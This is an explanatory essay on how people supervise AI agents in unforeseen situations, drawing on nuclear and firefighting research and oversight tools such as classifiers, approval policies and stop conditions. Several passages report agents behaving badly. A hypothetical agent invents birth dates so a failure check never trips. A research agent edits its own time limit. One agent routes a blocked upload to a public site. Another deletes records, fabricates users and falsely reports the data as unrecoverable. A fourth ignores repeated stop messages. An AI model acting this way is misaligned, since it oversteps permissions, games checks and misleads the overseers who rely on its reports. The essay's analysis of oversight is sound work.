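# Human oversight of AI agents in situations that no procedure anticipated

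## What it means for a situation to fall outside the procedures

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with some independence, using tools such as code, browsers and databases. Human oversight means watching an agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. Supervisors are the people with the duty and the means to do this, and they can stop, redirect or overrule the agent. They rely heavily on procedures, which are instructions written in advance for people or agents, such as emergency procedures, approval rules, stop conditions and runbooks (step-by-step guides that computer operators keep for routine jobs). Procedures can cover only what their writers foresaw. When an agent or the system around it does something unforeseen, the supervisors have to work out together what is happening and choose a response, often while the agent is still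 running.

In a hypothetical example, a telephone company uses an agent to copy two million customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. The agent's runbook covers dropped connections (try again), duplicate records (skip and log them) and a failure rate above 5% (halt the run). During the run, the new database starts rejecting records that lack a date of birth, which the old one allowed. The runbook doesn't cover rejected records. The agent has a goal and permission to write data, and it enters 1 January 1900 wherever the date is missing. The new database accepts these records, so the failure rate never reaches the level that would halt the run.

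Three people each see part of the situation. The engineer who launched the run watches its log, which shows a short burst of rejections and then none. The database owner is at home and gets an automatic alert that thousands of customers have the same date of birth, but does not know that an agent is running. The duty manager sees a progress bar, and she is the only one who knows that at six o'clock the company will switch off the old database and a billing program will start giving discounts to pensioners.

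Real agents have behaved like the one in the example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, recalls a research agent from the company Sakana AI that tried to edit the code to extend its time limit when its experiments overran. Passi and Singh point out that someone who gives an agent a goal hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent chooses how to reach the goal, including how to get round an obstacle that nobody mentioned.

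### Missing, wrong and unreachable guidance

The example as told is a case of missing guidance, but small changes would make it a case of wrong guidance or of good guidance that nobody finds. Suppose the runbook contained the step "if a record is rejected, correct its format and resubmit", which somebody wrote with stray spaces and reversed dates in mind. An agent that follows this step exactly may well produce the same false birthdays. Or suppose the database team has a good guide to rejected records (set them aside, ring the owner), but the only link to it is in the runbook step for a halted run. This run never halts, so nobody sees the link.

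All three cases occurred among nuclear plant operators, whose procedures are far stricter than any software team's. In an emergency, operators must take out the written procedures and follow them step by step. For *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) filmed crews from two plants in training simulators. Up to eleven crews from each plant went through two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse.

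In one scenario coolant leaked from the reactor's high-pressure circuit into a low-pressure system next to it, and the crews came to a step that directed them to find and isolate the leak, with no detail on how. Guidance was missing. At the other plant a procedure for exactly this kind of leak existed. The early symptoms, however, resembled those of an ordinary leak inside the containment building, and the procedures sent the crews down that path; either they could not get to the step with the link to the right procedure, or they got there when the plant did not meet the conditions for using it. A third scenario supplied wrong guidance. Crews restored the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and the rules then returned them to an earlier procedure, some of whose steps would have cut the supply off again. Most crews saw this and did not follow those steps. That was a departure,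 an intentional action that the procedure step in force does not direct. (A slip or a misreading is a mistake, not a departure.)

The researchers built these scenarios to be difficult, so the study does not measure how often procedures fail in ordinary operation. It does show that whether a situation is "unanticipated" depends on whose knowledge is considered. A background document to the procedures noted that the clash over the water supply could arise and left it to the operators' judgement. Somebody had therefore foreseen the clash, but the procedure the operator was reading still gave him a wrong instruction.

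Better foresight would reduce the number of unanticipated situations but not eliminate them. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, divide events into familiar ones, unfamiliar ones that designers anticipated, and ones that nobody anticipated, for which operators must improvise. Designers of a large plant cannot list everything that might happen, so they work from representative classes of accident that they judge likely and severe enough to consider, and something significant may always lie outside the set. Vicente and Rasmussen also cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, in which the errors that caused accidents arose when operators met situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. Reviews of accidents leave out the surprises that people handled well, so they are evidence that such situations are dangerous,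 but not that people usually fail in them.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen, then at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, drew the distinction that most clearly shows what an unanticipated situation demands of people. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs no conscious control, like the engineer's typing. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as trying again when the connection drops. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins where the person has no rule. They must then state the goal explicitly, think of possible plans and test them against the goal, either by trial and error or in their head, using a mental model of how the system works. For example, the engineer can find out what the billing program will do with a customer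 born in 1900 only by reasoning about how the program uses ages.

People have to work at this third level in an unanticipated situation because a rule condenses what worked before. At the rule-based level, they treat an indication as a sign, a cue for a known action, which does not help them predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. To predict that, they have to treat the indication as what Rasmussen calls a symbol, information about how the system functions. For example, someone who treats the falling count of rejections as a sign will conclude that the trouble is over, while someone who treats it as a symbol will be alarmed, because something must have supplied the missing birth dates.

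People find it hard to shift from following rules to reasoning about the system. Rasmussen quotes testimony to Congress by operators from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One operator had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much water because he was interpreting it through the emergency procedure. Another said the crew was still trying to decide which procedure to follow, when nobody had written the one they needed. These two quotations illustrate the difficulty but don't prove that it is general. Rasmussen also insists that the levels interact, so a person can follow a rule and reason about its effects at the same time, but a crew that is still looking for a rule has not yet begun to reason about the plant.

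### From explanation to action

The reasoning has parts that can fail separately. Sensemaking is building and revising an explanation of events that do not fit what people expected. In the example, it begins when the database owner asks why thousands of customers share a birthday. Supervisors' situation assessment is the explanation they have reached at a given moment. At two o'clock, the engineer's assessment is "a batch of bad records, now dealt with".

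Roth and colleagues use "situation assessment" for both the process and its result. They stress that it is broader than diagnosis, because people also need to explain normal behaviour. An assessment can be useful even if it is incomplete or wrong, because it produces expectations. If the engineer is right, the records in the new database should match those in the old one. The owner's report about the birthdays shows that they don't, which gives the engineer a reason to look for a better explanation. Holding to the first explanation while evidence against it accumulates is called fixation.

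Response planning means choosing a course of action based on a situation assessment. Written procedures make most of these choices in advance, but Roth and colleagues observe that operators must still judge whether the written steps will achieve their current goals, and adapt the steps if not. Once the engineer knows where the birthdays came from, the goal changes from finishing by six to keeping a true copy of the records, so the new plan is to postpone the switch-off.

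She cannot carry out that plan alone. The migration is a joint activity, work in which several people or machines depend on one another and must coordinate to succeed. It requires shared understanding, which means enough agreement about what is happening, who is doing what and what comes next for people's actions to fit together. The duty manager needs to know that the old database holds the only reliable copy, that the engineer is halting the agent, and that the switch-off must wait for the owner's go-ahead, but she doesn't need to know how the new database checks a date.

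### How people supervise agents in 2026

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening, typically while it runs, to reduce risk. According to the report, effective oversight requires that the overseer have access to the relevant facts, power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. At the telephone company, the first two are split between the engineer, who can halt the agent but has not heard of the birthdays, and the owner, who has seen them but has no control over the agent.

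Passi and Singh divide the work by time, into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it. Steering means setting limits and giving directions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is limited by a sandbox, which fixes what it can technically do, such as where it can write, and by an approval policy, which fixes when it must ask before acting. Approval settings range from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. Under the network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the agent may reach expected destinations, may not reach forbidden ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The last rule covers cases that nobody listed, but it works only because software can recognise an unlisted address, and an unlisted way of filling in a form is much harder to recognise.

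During the run, supervisors watch the agent's actions and approve or refuse some of them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most single requests are probably harmless, but the company concluded that many people click by reflex. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its non-enterprise subscription plans have by default sent each action to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this still leaves 11%. The planted commands were also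 clearly dangerous, so the trial does not show how often testers or the classifier would catch an action that looks like routine work, such as entering an invented birthday in a table the agent is allowed to edit.

OpenAI has made a similar change with Auto-review, which sends requests to leave the sandbox to a separate agent because the agent doing the task is under pressure to treat the boundary as another obstacle. Sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt more often when something looks odd, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

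Checking each action separately can miss the problem in the example, where altering one record is trivial but altering forty thousand is not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August, partly to extend its monitoring.

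Auditors reconstruct afterwards what the agent did and check whether it did it properly. They may have a lot of material to review. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Auditors would find the false birthdays, but after six o'clock the errors would already be in customers' bills.

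### What a supervisor can do

Once something unexpected is under way, a supervisor has six main options.

- Stop the agent. This helps if it leaves a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without further harm while people work out what happened. At two in the morning, with the old database still running, it does.
- Cut its permissions. Without write access the agent can do no more damage, and it can still list the records that it changed.
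- Redirect it, for instance by telling it to set rejected records aside untouched and copy the rest. This presumes that the engineer has understood the rejections.
- Take over. Someone must first establish how far the agent got, and two million records are a lot to move by hand.
- Wait for more information. A call to the database owner may settle the matter, at the price of more false birthdays in the meantime.
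- Let it continue. If 1 January 1900 turned out to be the company's agreed code for "unknown", this would be the right choice.

The changes can be reversed after any of these if the old values still exist. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its credentials. The telephone company would also have to decide who may postpone the switch-off.

### Where opinions divide

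There are four views on what supervisors should rely on when a situation falls outside the procedures. The first is that they need better procedures, including symptom-based ones that respond to measured conditions without requiring anyone to know the cause, and should stop the agent when no procedure applies. The second is that they should rely on the trained judgement of people who understand the system well enough to act without a rule. The third is that agents should be redesigned so that, when in difficulty, they make their situation and next steps clear to their supervisors and coordinate with them. The fourth and most sceptical view is that human supervisors cannot be the main safeguard, and that most of the protection must come from technical limits, automatic checks and the organisations that build and deploy agents.

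They disagree about whether departures from procedure help or do harm, and whether several people who each know part of the situation can reach a shared understanding in time to act on it. They also disagree about whether findings from reactors and cockpits apply to AI agents, and under what conditions supervision of unexpected situations works or fails.

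## The case for better procedures and for stopping when they run out

Supporters of the first view distrust improvisation. Someone without a rule to follow has to reason about the system, and in an emergency she must do it quickly and with partial information. If she reasons badly, she may switch off the equipment that was keeping everyone safe. The people who write a procedure can spend months on it, question the designers and test it in a simulator. Supporters therefore want the thinking done in advance, and they prefer stopping to improvising when the written steps run out.

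### Three Mile Island

The accident behind this view began just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water in the reactor's own circuit grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and eight seconds after the pumps failed, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. So far the plant had behaved as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours.

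The operators relied on a control panel light that suggested the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains in its summary of the accident that the operators also had no instrument for the depth of water over the core. They judged by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the circuit under pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. Because that level was rising, they concluded that the reactor had plenty of water. But the water in the reactor had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water out of the reactor and up into the tank.

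Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and sent in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because without the cushion of steam they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the circuit. As the level climbed, they cut the flow to under 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was no longer under water and overheated. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

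They had evidence against their explanation. The pressure was falling while the level rose, which none of them had seen in the plant or in the simulator. The pipe behind the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of their emergency procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to readings near 200°F, and they attributed the rest to leftover heat. Over a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell far behind and at one point jammed.

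*The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) lists eight human errors in the accident. Three came before it started, including running the plant with the leaking valve. The other five all involved failing to recognise what was happening, or recognising it late. Supporters of the first view take the central lesson of the accident to be that the plant's safety depended on a correct diagnosis, which the people on shift could not make in time.

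Supporters of better procedures can add that others had seen the danger before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. Nothing serious followed because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer, an official at the regulator and an engineer at another power company each pointed out the problem, but none of their warnings reached the Three Mile Island operators as a clear instruction.

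The accident is also evidence against bad rules, which did as much harm as improvisation. The operators were following a rule from their training when they cut the water, and the Kemeny Commission judged some of their written procedures inadequate, including the one for a loss of coolant. The best reply is that the rule from training was dangerous because the operators had to know how much water the reactor held to apply it safely, and they were wrong about that.

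### How symptom-based procedures work

An event-based procedure deals with a named accident, such as a broken pipe, so operators have to identify the accident before they can choose the procedure. After Three Mile Island, the industry added steps that start from symptoms. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, the new procedures cover a much wider range of possible accidents, including some that the designers had not planned for.

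*Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) explains the idea through the procedures that most pressurized water reactors use. The group of plant owners that maintains these procedures uses "diagnosis" to mean finding the guidance that fits the plant's present state, rather than finding the cause.

The writers start with safety functions, which are conditions that must hold whatever has gone wrong. Hanauer mentions stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and closing the barriers against a release of radioactivity. For each function, they decide which measurements show that it is in danger and set limits for them. They arrange these limits in status trees, which are branching charts of questions about instrument readings. Each tree shows the status of one function.

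During an emergency, the crew works through the main procedure, reading values and taking the prescribed action when a value passes its limit. The crew also keeps checking the status trees. If several functions are in danger, the procedures fix the order in which to deal with them, so nobody has to argue about it at the time. A status tree result or a reading may then send the crew to a different procedure, which is called a transition. Foldout pages, which the crew keeps in view, list conditions that could arise at any moment, so the crew can make a transition without first reaching a particular step.

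Suppose a status tree at Three Mile Island had included the question "is the pressure high enough to keep water at this temperature from boiling?" A few minutes into the accident, the answer was no. A procedure could then have directed the operators to keep the emergency pumps at full flow whatever the pressurizer level, and they would not have needed to know about the valve.

A transition between procedures works only if the right reading is present when the crew checks for it. In 1993 a steam generator tube ruptured at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The procedure's test for a ruptured tube relied on radiation alarms, and twice the alarms were off when the crew reached that step, so they followed the text past the right procedure. Their training had discouraged them from repeating steps. The crew had already worked out that a tube had ruptured when they moved to a guideline for restoring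 a safety function, which deals with lost coolant whatever the cause. This gave them another chance to go through the diagnosis, and by then the radiation readings had returned. They brought the plant to a safe state.

Supporters of strict procedures can point out that the guideline worked even though the procedure had missed the cause. But no step had directed the crew to the guideline, and Massaiu counts their use of it as an autonomous decision.

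### Complete coverage or protection from the worst

Massaiu builds on a classification by Roth and colleagues to describe three interpretations of what such procedures are for. Two are strict, and the third is looser and lets operators use their judgement.

On the complete-coverage reading, the procedures give detailed guidance for every contingency. Operators follow them to the letter and use discretion only where the text explicitly calls for it. If a crew has had to act on its own initiative, the procedure is at fault and needs rewriting.

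On the worst-outcome reading, the procedures cannot cover every situation in detail, but they cover enough to prevent damage to the core. Supporters accept that strict compliance will sometimes be slow or clumsy. They worry more about errors of commission, which are harmful actions that nobody had called for. The classic example is cutting the water at Three Mile Island. Supporters think managers should retrain a crew that has acted on its own initiative.

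The complete-coverage reading is hard to defend. Massaiu cites studies of significant events at nuclear plants, most of which involved untypical conditions, such as several pieces of equipment out of service at once, misleading instruments or situations that the procedures did not address. Rewriting a procedure closes a gap only after somebody has found it, and Davis-Besse shows that even then the lesson may not reach other plants. The worst-outcome reading is easier to defend because it admits the gaps and makes a narrower claim. But it depends on compliance preventing the worst outcomes, and in the simulator studies that Massaiu reviews, the crews that followed procedures more strictly did worse, though the researchers had deliberately designed some of the scenarios to make literal compliance awkward.

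He also separates the risk of following a plan that doesn't work from the risk of adapting in a way that doesn't work. Researchers know a good deal about the first risk because they can compare many past events with the written plans, but they have much less evidence on how well crews adapt.

The telephone company's two million customer records show the difference. On the complete-coverage reading, the company adds a step for missing dates of birth, then runs into a problem with postcodes the next month. On the worst-outcome reading, it decides that it must not switch off the old database while the new one holds false records, and it writes a check that catches this whatever the cause.

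### Stop conditions and playbooks for agents

For an agent, such a check takes the form of a stop condition. The runbook's limit on failures was one, but the agent could keep failures low without copying the records correctly. It would be better to check the data itself. A separate program could compare randomly chosen copies with the originals and halt the run at the first unexplained difference. This would not require a theory about the agent. If 40,000 of the two million records have false birthdays, spread evenly, then 2% of the copies are wrong, and a random sample of 200 would miss all of them with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

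Claude Code's rule of going back to a person after repeated blocks is the same kind of stop condition, because it applies whatever the reason for the blocks.

A playbook sets out what people do after an agent is stopped, for example who revokes its credentials and who calls the owner of the data. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), issued voluntary guidance on this stage, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is meant to help developers of the most advanced systems prevent, prepare for and quickly respond to incidents in which those systems do not act as intended or authorised. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence",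 or SI, instead of artificial intelligence because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if, for example, the agent is obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

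No one instructed the agent to invent birthdays. Whether this was also a control incident depends on whether "copy the records truthfully" counts as an implicit policy and whether 40,000 false birthdays are significant. Most people would probably answer yes to both. But the definition also depends on whether an attacker was involved, which the engineer may not know at two in the morning. It is therefore better suited to reporting and comparing incidents than to deciding whether to stop one, because she has to decide before she knows the cause.

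Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, including with a stop button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. A migration of customer records would probably not count as high-risk. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, criticises Article 14 for leaving open whether people must oversee single operations or their combined outcome.

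### When to stop

Simple arithmetic often supports stopping by default, even though it can seem timid. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that at two o'clock the engineer hears about the birthdays and cannot tell whether they are an error or the company's agreed code for "unknown".

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is harmful, H the harm if it continues and S the cost of stopping. If she lets the agent run, the expected loss is p × H. If she stops it, she pays S whether or not anything was wrong. She should therefore stop when p × H is greater than S, which is the same as

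p > S/H.

Suppose stopping costs $5,000 in overtime and delay, and each further minute of false birthdays adds $1,000 of harm. From two o'clock to six is 240 minutes, so H is $240,000 and S/H is about 2%. She should let the agent run on unchecked only if she is about 98% sure that the birthdays are harmless. This caution leads to many false alarms. If she stopped runs when p was just above the threshold, about 47 of every 48 stops would be unnecessary.

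She could also wait and find out. Suppose that t minutes of waiting would reveal the truth, and that harm accrues at h per minute. If the action is harmful, she loses h × t while she waits and then pays S to stop. If it is harmless, she loses nothing. The expected cost of waiting is p × (h × t + S), and this is lower than the certain cost S of stopping at once only when

p × h × t < (1 − p) × S.

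With S = $5,000 and h = $1,000, the longest wait that is worthwhile falls quickly as p rises.

| Probability that the action is harmful | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 minutes |
| 0.1 | 45 minutes |
| 0.2 | 20 minutes |
| 0.5 | 5 minutes |
| 0.8 | 1 minute 15 seconds |

If it takes ten minutes to reach the database owner and get an answer, the engineer should leave the agent running while she calls only if p is below one third. If p is higher, she should stop the agent first. The owner may also not pick up. If the call settles the matter with probability q, and the engineer stops the agent when it doesn't, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes q × (1 − p) × S. If q is one half, every waiting time in the table halves.

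The case for waiting is also weaker when stopping is cheap. If the company designs the migration so that a pause costs $100 instead of $5,000, the longest worthwhile wait at p = 0.1 drops from 45 minutes to 54 seconds. Much of the practical advice that follows from the first view is to keep S small, for example by having the agent work in batches with a clean break after each.

Assuming a steady cost of $1,000 a minute is convenient but probably wrong in this example. The company can undo most of the damage at modest cost until the switch-off at six, so waiting would be cheap for most of the night but very expensive at ten to six.

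### Difficulties with stopping

The calculation can begin only after somebody notices something. A stop condition can detect a problem automatically, but only if somebody foresaw the condition, and this view was supposed to cope with events that nobody foresaw. Huang describes an entrepreneur who spent days building a product with a coding agent from Replit and wrote his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up 4,000 users and wrongly reported that the deleted data could not be recovered. According to Huang, each step was plausible by itself and none triggered a hard stop. A rule that halted the agent whenever the number of records fell might have caught the deletion, but an agent can also satisfy that rule by adding false records.

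Supporters can reply that they need to foresee only the kinds of damage that matter, which are far fewer than the causes. The reply is convincing for a reactor, where public safety depends on a few physical functions. Nobody has an equally short list for an agent with access to email, databases and payments. Huang reports a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified automatically. This would answer the objection to the first view, but it would also exclude much of the open-ended work that people want agents to do.

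It is also unclear where p comes from. For a familiar kind of failure, the engineer could count how often it had done harm before, but for an unfamiliar one her estimate rests on the same explanation of events that may be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island would have put a low probability on a serious loss of coolant while it was happening. The formula helps most when H is so much larger than S that a rough guess will do, since few people could honestly claim to be 98% sure about an event they had never seen. It helps least in the middle range, where raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the result from 45 minutes to five. H can be just as uncertain. At the telephone company, only the duty manager knows about the discounts, so the engineer might estimate the harm at a few hours of cleanup and rationally let the agent continue.

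The arithmetic also assumes that a stopped system does no further harm. At Three Mile Island the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the core was wrecked anyway because radioactive material left over from fission kept producing about 6% of the earlier heat. Even when shut down, the reactor was not safe without a working supply of water. Some agent tasks are also unsafe to stop partway. Huang mentions an Amazon coding tool whose plan to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment set off a 13-hour outage. A supervisor who stopped such a tool between the two steps would be left with no environment at all. For a task like that, S may be as large as H, so the supervisor should consider the effects of stopping before the task begins.

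In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the United States and four other countries issued guidance on adopting agents that supports the same approach. In a passage that the software company TinyFish quotes, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains.

A correct decision to stop an agent achieves nothing if the agent carries on. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting emails without her approval. She sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, in different words each time, but it continued.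 According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she stopped it only by running to the computer that hosted it and killing its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue says the real inbox was too big. An agent's working memory holds a limited amount of text, and when it fills up, the software condenses the older text, a step called compaction. According to Yue, this step lost her instruction to wait, which she had given in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that a rule in the agent's separate memory file would have survived, and that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to the plain message "stop". If they were right, a working stop command existed, but she did not know its exact form. The agent later said that it remembered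 the instruction and violated it, which doesn't fit her account, but a language model can produce such an apology whether or not it is accurate. All the reports rely on what Yue posted, and nobody appears to have published a technical investigation.

The case still shows a weakness in many arrangements for stopping an agent. Yue's messages reached the agent as more text to interpret, through the same channel that had already failed to preserve her first instruction. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the agent's cooperation, and it helped that the agent ran on one computer in her home. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services. They discussed revoking the agent's credentials as well.

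Supervisors also need a way to check that the agent has stopped. The light at Three Mile Island showed only that a command had been sent to the valve, and a message marked as sent on a phone likewise doesn't show that the agent has obeyed it. At the telephone company, the engineer would have to revoke the agent's access to the new database, then watch the count of new records until she was sure it had stopped rising.

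## The case for trained judgement

After the engineer at the telephone company has stopped the agent, she has no more instructions to follow. She still has to find out what the agent did to the records, and somebody has to decide about the switch-off at six. Supporters of the second view think that in most surprises the written steps eventually run out and people have to rely on what they understand. They therefore argue that an organisation should put at least as much effort into preparing its people as into writing steps.

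Advocates of trained judgement argue that whoever writes a procedure has to guess at events that haven't happened yet, while the people on shift can see them. Massaiu (2018) writes in *Naturalistic decision making in process control* that when automation fails in unexpected ways or instruments give false readings, "there are no standards of correct performance" until after the fact, and operators have to work out a response from their understanding of the plant. In *Leading With Resilience*, Sutcliffe likewise argues that organisations should build the ability to recover from surprises because no system is perfect, and that those that recover best concentrate on repairs, workarounds and improvisation instead of dwelling on the signs they missed.

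Supporters also point out that people need judgement even to use a good procedure, because somebody must recognise that it fits the situation and notice when it no longer does.

### Mann Gulch

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) is the best-known analysis of people overwhelmed by a surprise. It draws on a book by Norman Maclean about a forest fire in Montana that killed 13 men on 5 August 1949. Spotters in the aircraft had taken the fire for a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround by ten the next morning. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed nearby, and their radio smashed on landing. They met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours.

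The foreman, Wagner Dodge, thought the thick forest near the landing place might be a death trap. He told his deputy, William Hellman, to lead the men across the gulch and down towards the river while he and the ranger ate a meal. Dodge returned to the head of the line at 5:40 and saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men around and led them up a steep slope through tall grass, but flames 30 feet high were gaining on them at 610 feet a minute. He shouted to them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, because the main fire would have no fuel there.

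Nobody joined Dodge, who survived by lying in the ashes. Two others, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crack in the ridge, and everyone else died.

Weick asks why the men did not see sooner that their explanation was wrong. They had grown uneasy, but each took cues from the others. They saw the foreman stop to eat and another man photograph the flames, and took this as a sign that the fire was not serious. Such fixation is harder to break in a group because every calm person reassures the rest.

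The crew's organisation was failing too. The deputy normally walked last, repeated the foreman's orders and made sure the men understood them. With Hellman in front, nobody did that job. The line stretched out, and the men, who barely knew one another, could not compare impressions over the noise. In Weick's view, the order to drop their tools destroyed what was left of the crew's organisation, because men running from a fire without tools no longer felt like firefighters and so had less reason to obey a foreman.

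His central claim is that each of these two failures made the other worse. As the roles broke down, the men had fewer ways of finding out what was happening, and as they understood less, they had less reason to keep to their roles. He thinks a crew can reverse the process if its members respond to confusion by paying more attention to one another.

Dodge had more years in the Forest Service than anyone else in the crew. He knew that a fire needs fuel, and would have known the service's four guidelines for emergencies: start a backfire if possible, get to a ridge where the fuel is thin, turn into the fire and work through it, and choose for yourself where the fire hits you. Weick says the escape fire fits all four, though he admits this is a bit of a stretch. Dodge had apparently never heard of the technique, but he could put it together from what he knew. The others saw a second fire across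 their only way out. Hellman seems to have shouted that he was getting out of there, and Dodge had no time to explain.

Supporters of trained judgement conclude that one skilled improviser is not enough, because the others have to recognise a good improvisation when they see one. Weick suggests that each member of a crew should be able to imagine doing everyone's role. A smokejumper who had asked himself what the foreman was looking for might have answered "a way out" and understood the second fire. At the telephone company, the engineer could ask herself what the database owner would check.

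The analysis is persuasive, but the evidence for parts of it is thin. Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge was long dead, and the two remaining survivors remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than the minutes after. Nobody can know what the dead men felt about their tools. Smoke, noise and terror might be enough to explain why they ignored the order, even if they had not lost their sense of identity. There is better evidence that the crew had talked very little all afternoon and that Dodge had done nothing beforehand to build it into a team.

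### How experienced people choose an action

Dodge had no time to draw up a list of options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, by Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), suggests that experienced people rarely draw one up. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action existed, even if the officer had thought of only one. At 127 of these points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options at only 18 points and constructed a new option at the other 11. They made 132 of the decisions in less than a minute.

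The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. An officer matches what he sees to a type of situation he knows from experience. From the type, he knows which goals matter, what to expect next and what to do. If he has doubts and a little time, he first imagines carrying out the action. He goes ahead if it works in his imagination, adjusts it if it nearly works, and otherwise rejects it and considers another. He examines options one at a time, so he always has something ready to do. The model's most important claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one.

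One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a sign at a highway overpass. The standard harness fastens at the front, and she was face down. He imagined turning her over but rejected the idea because it would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he could think of no simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind. This took him less than a minute. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of firefighters on a ladder below. He realised later that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. In the model, people quickly find an action that seems good enough, though it may not be the best one or even work as they imagined.

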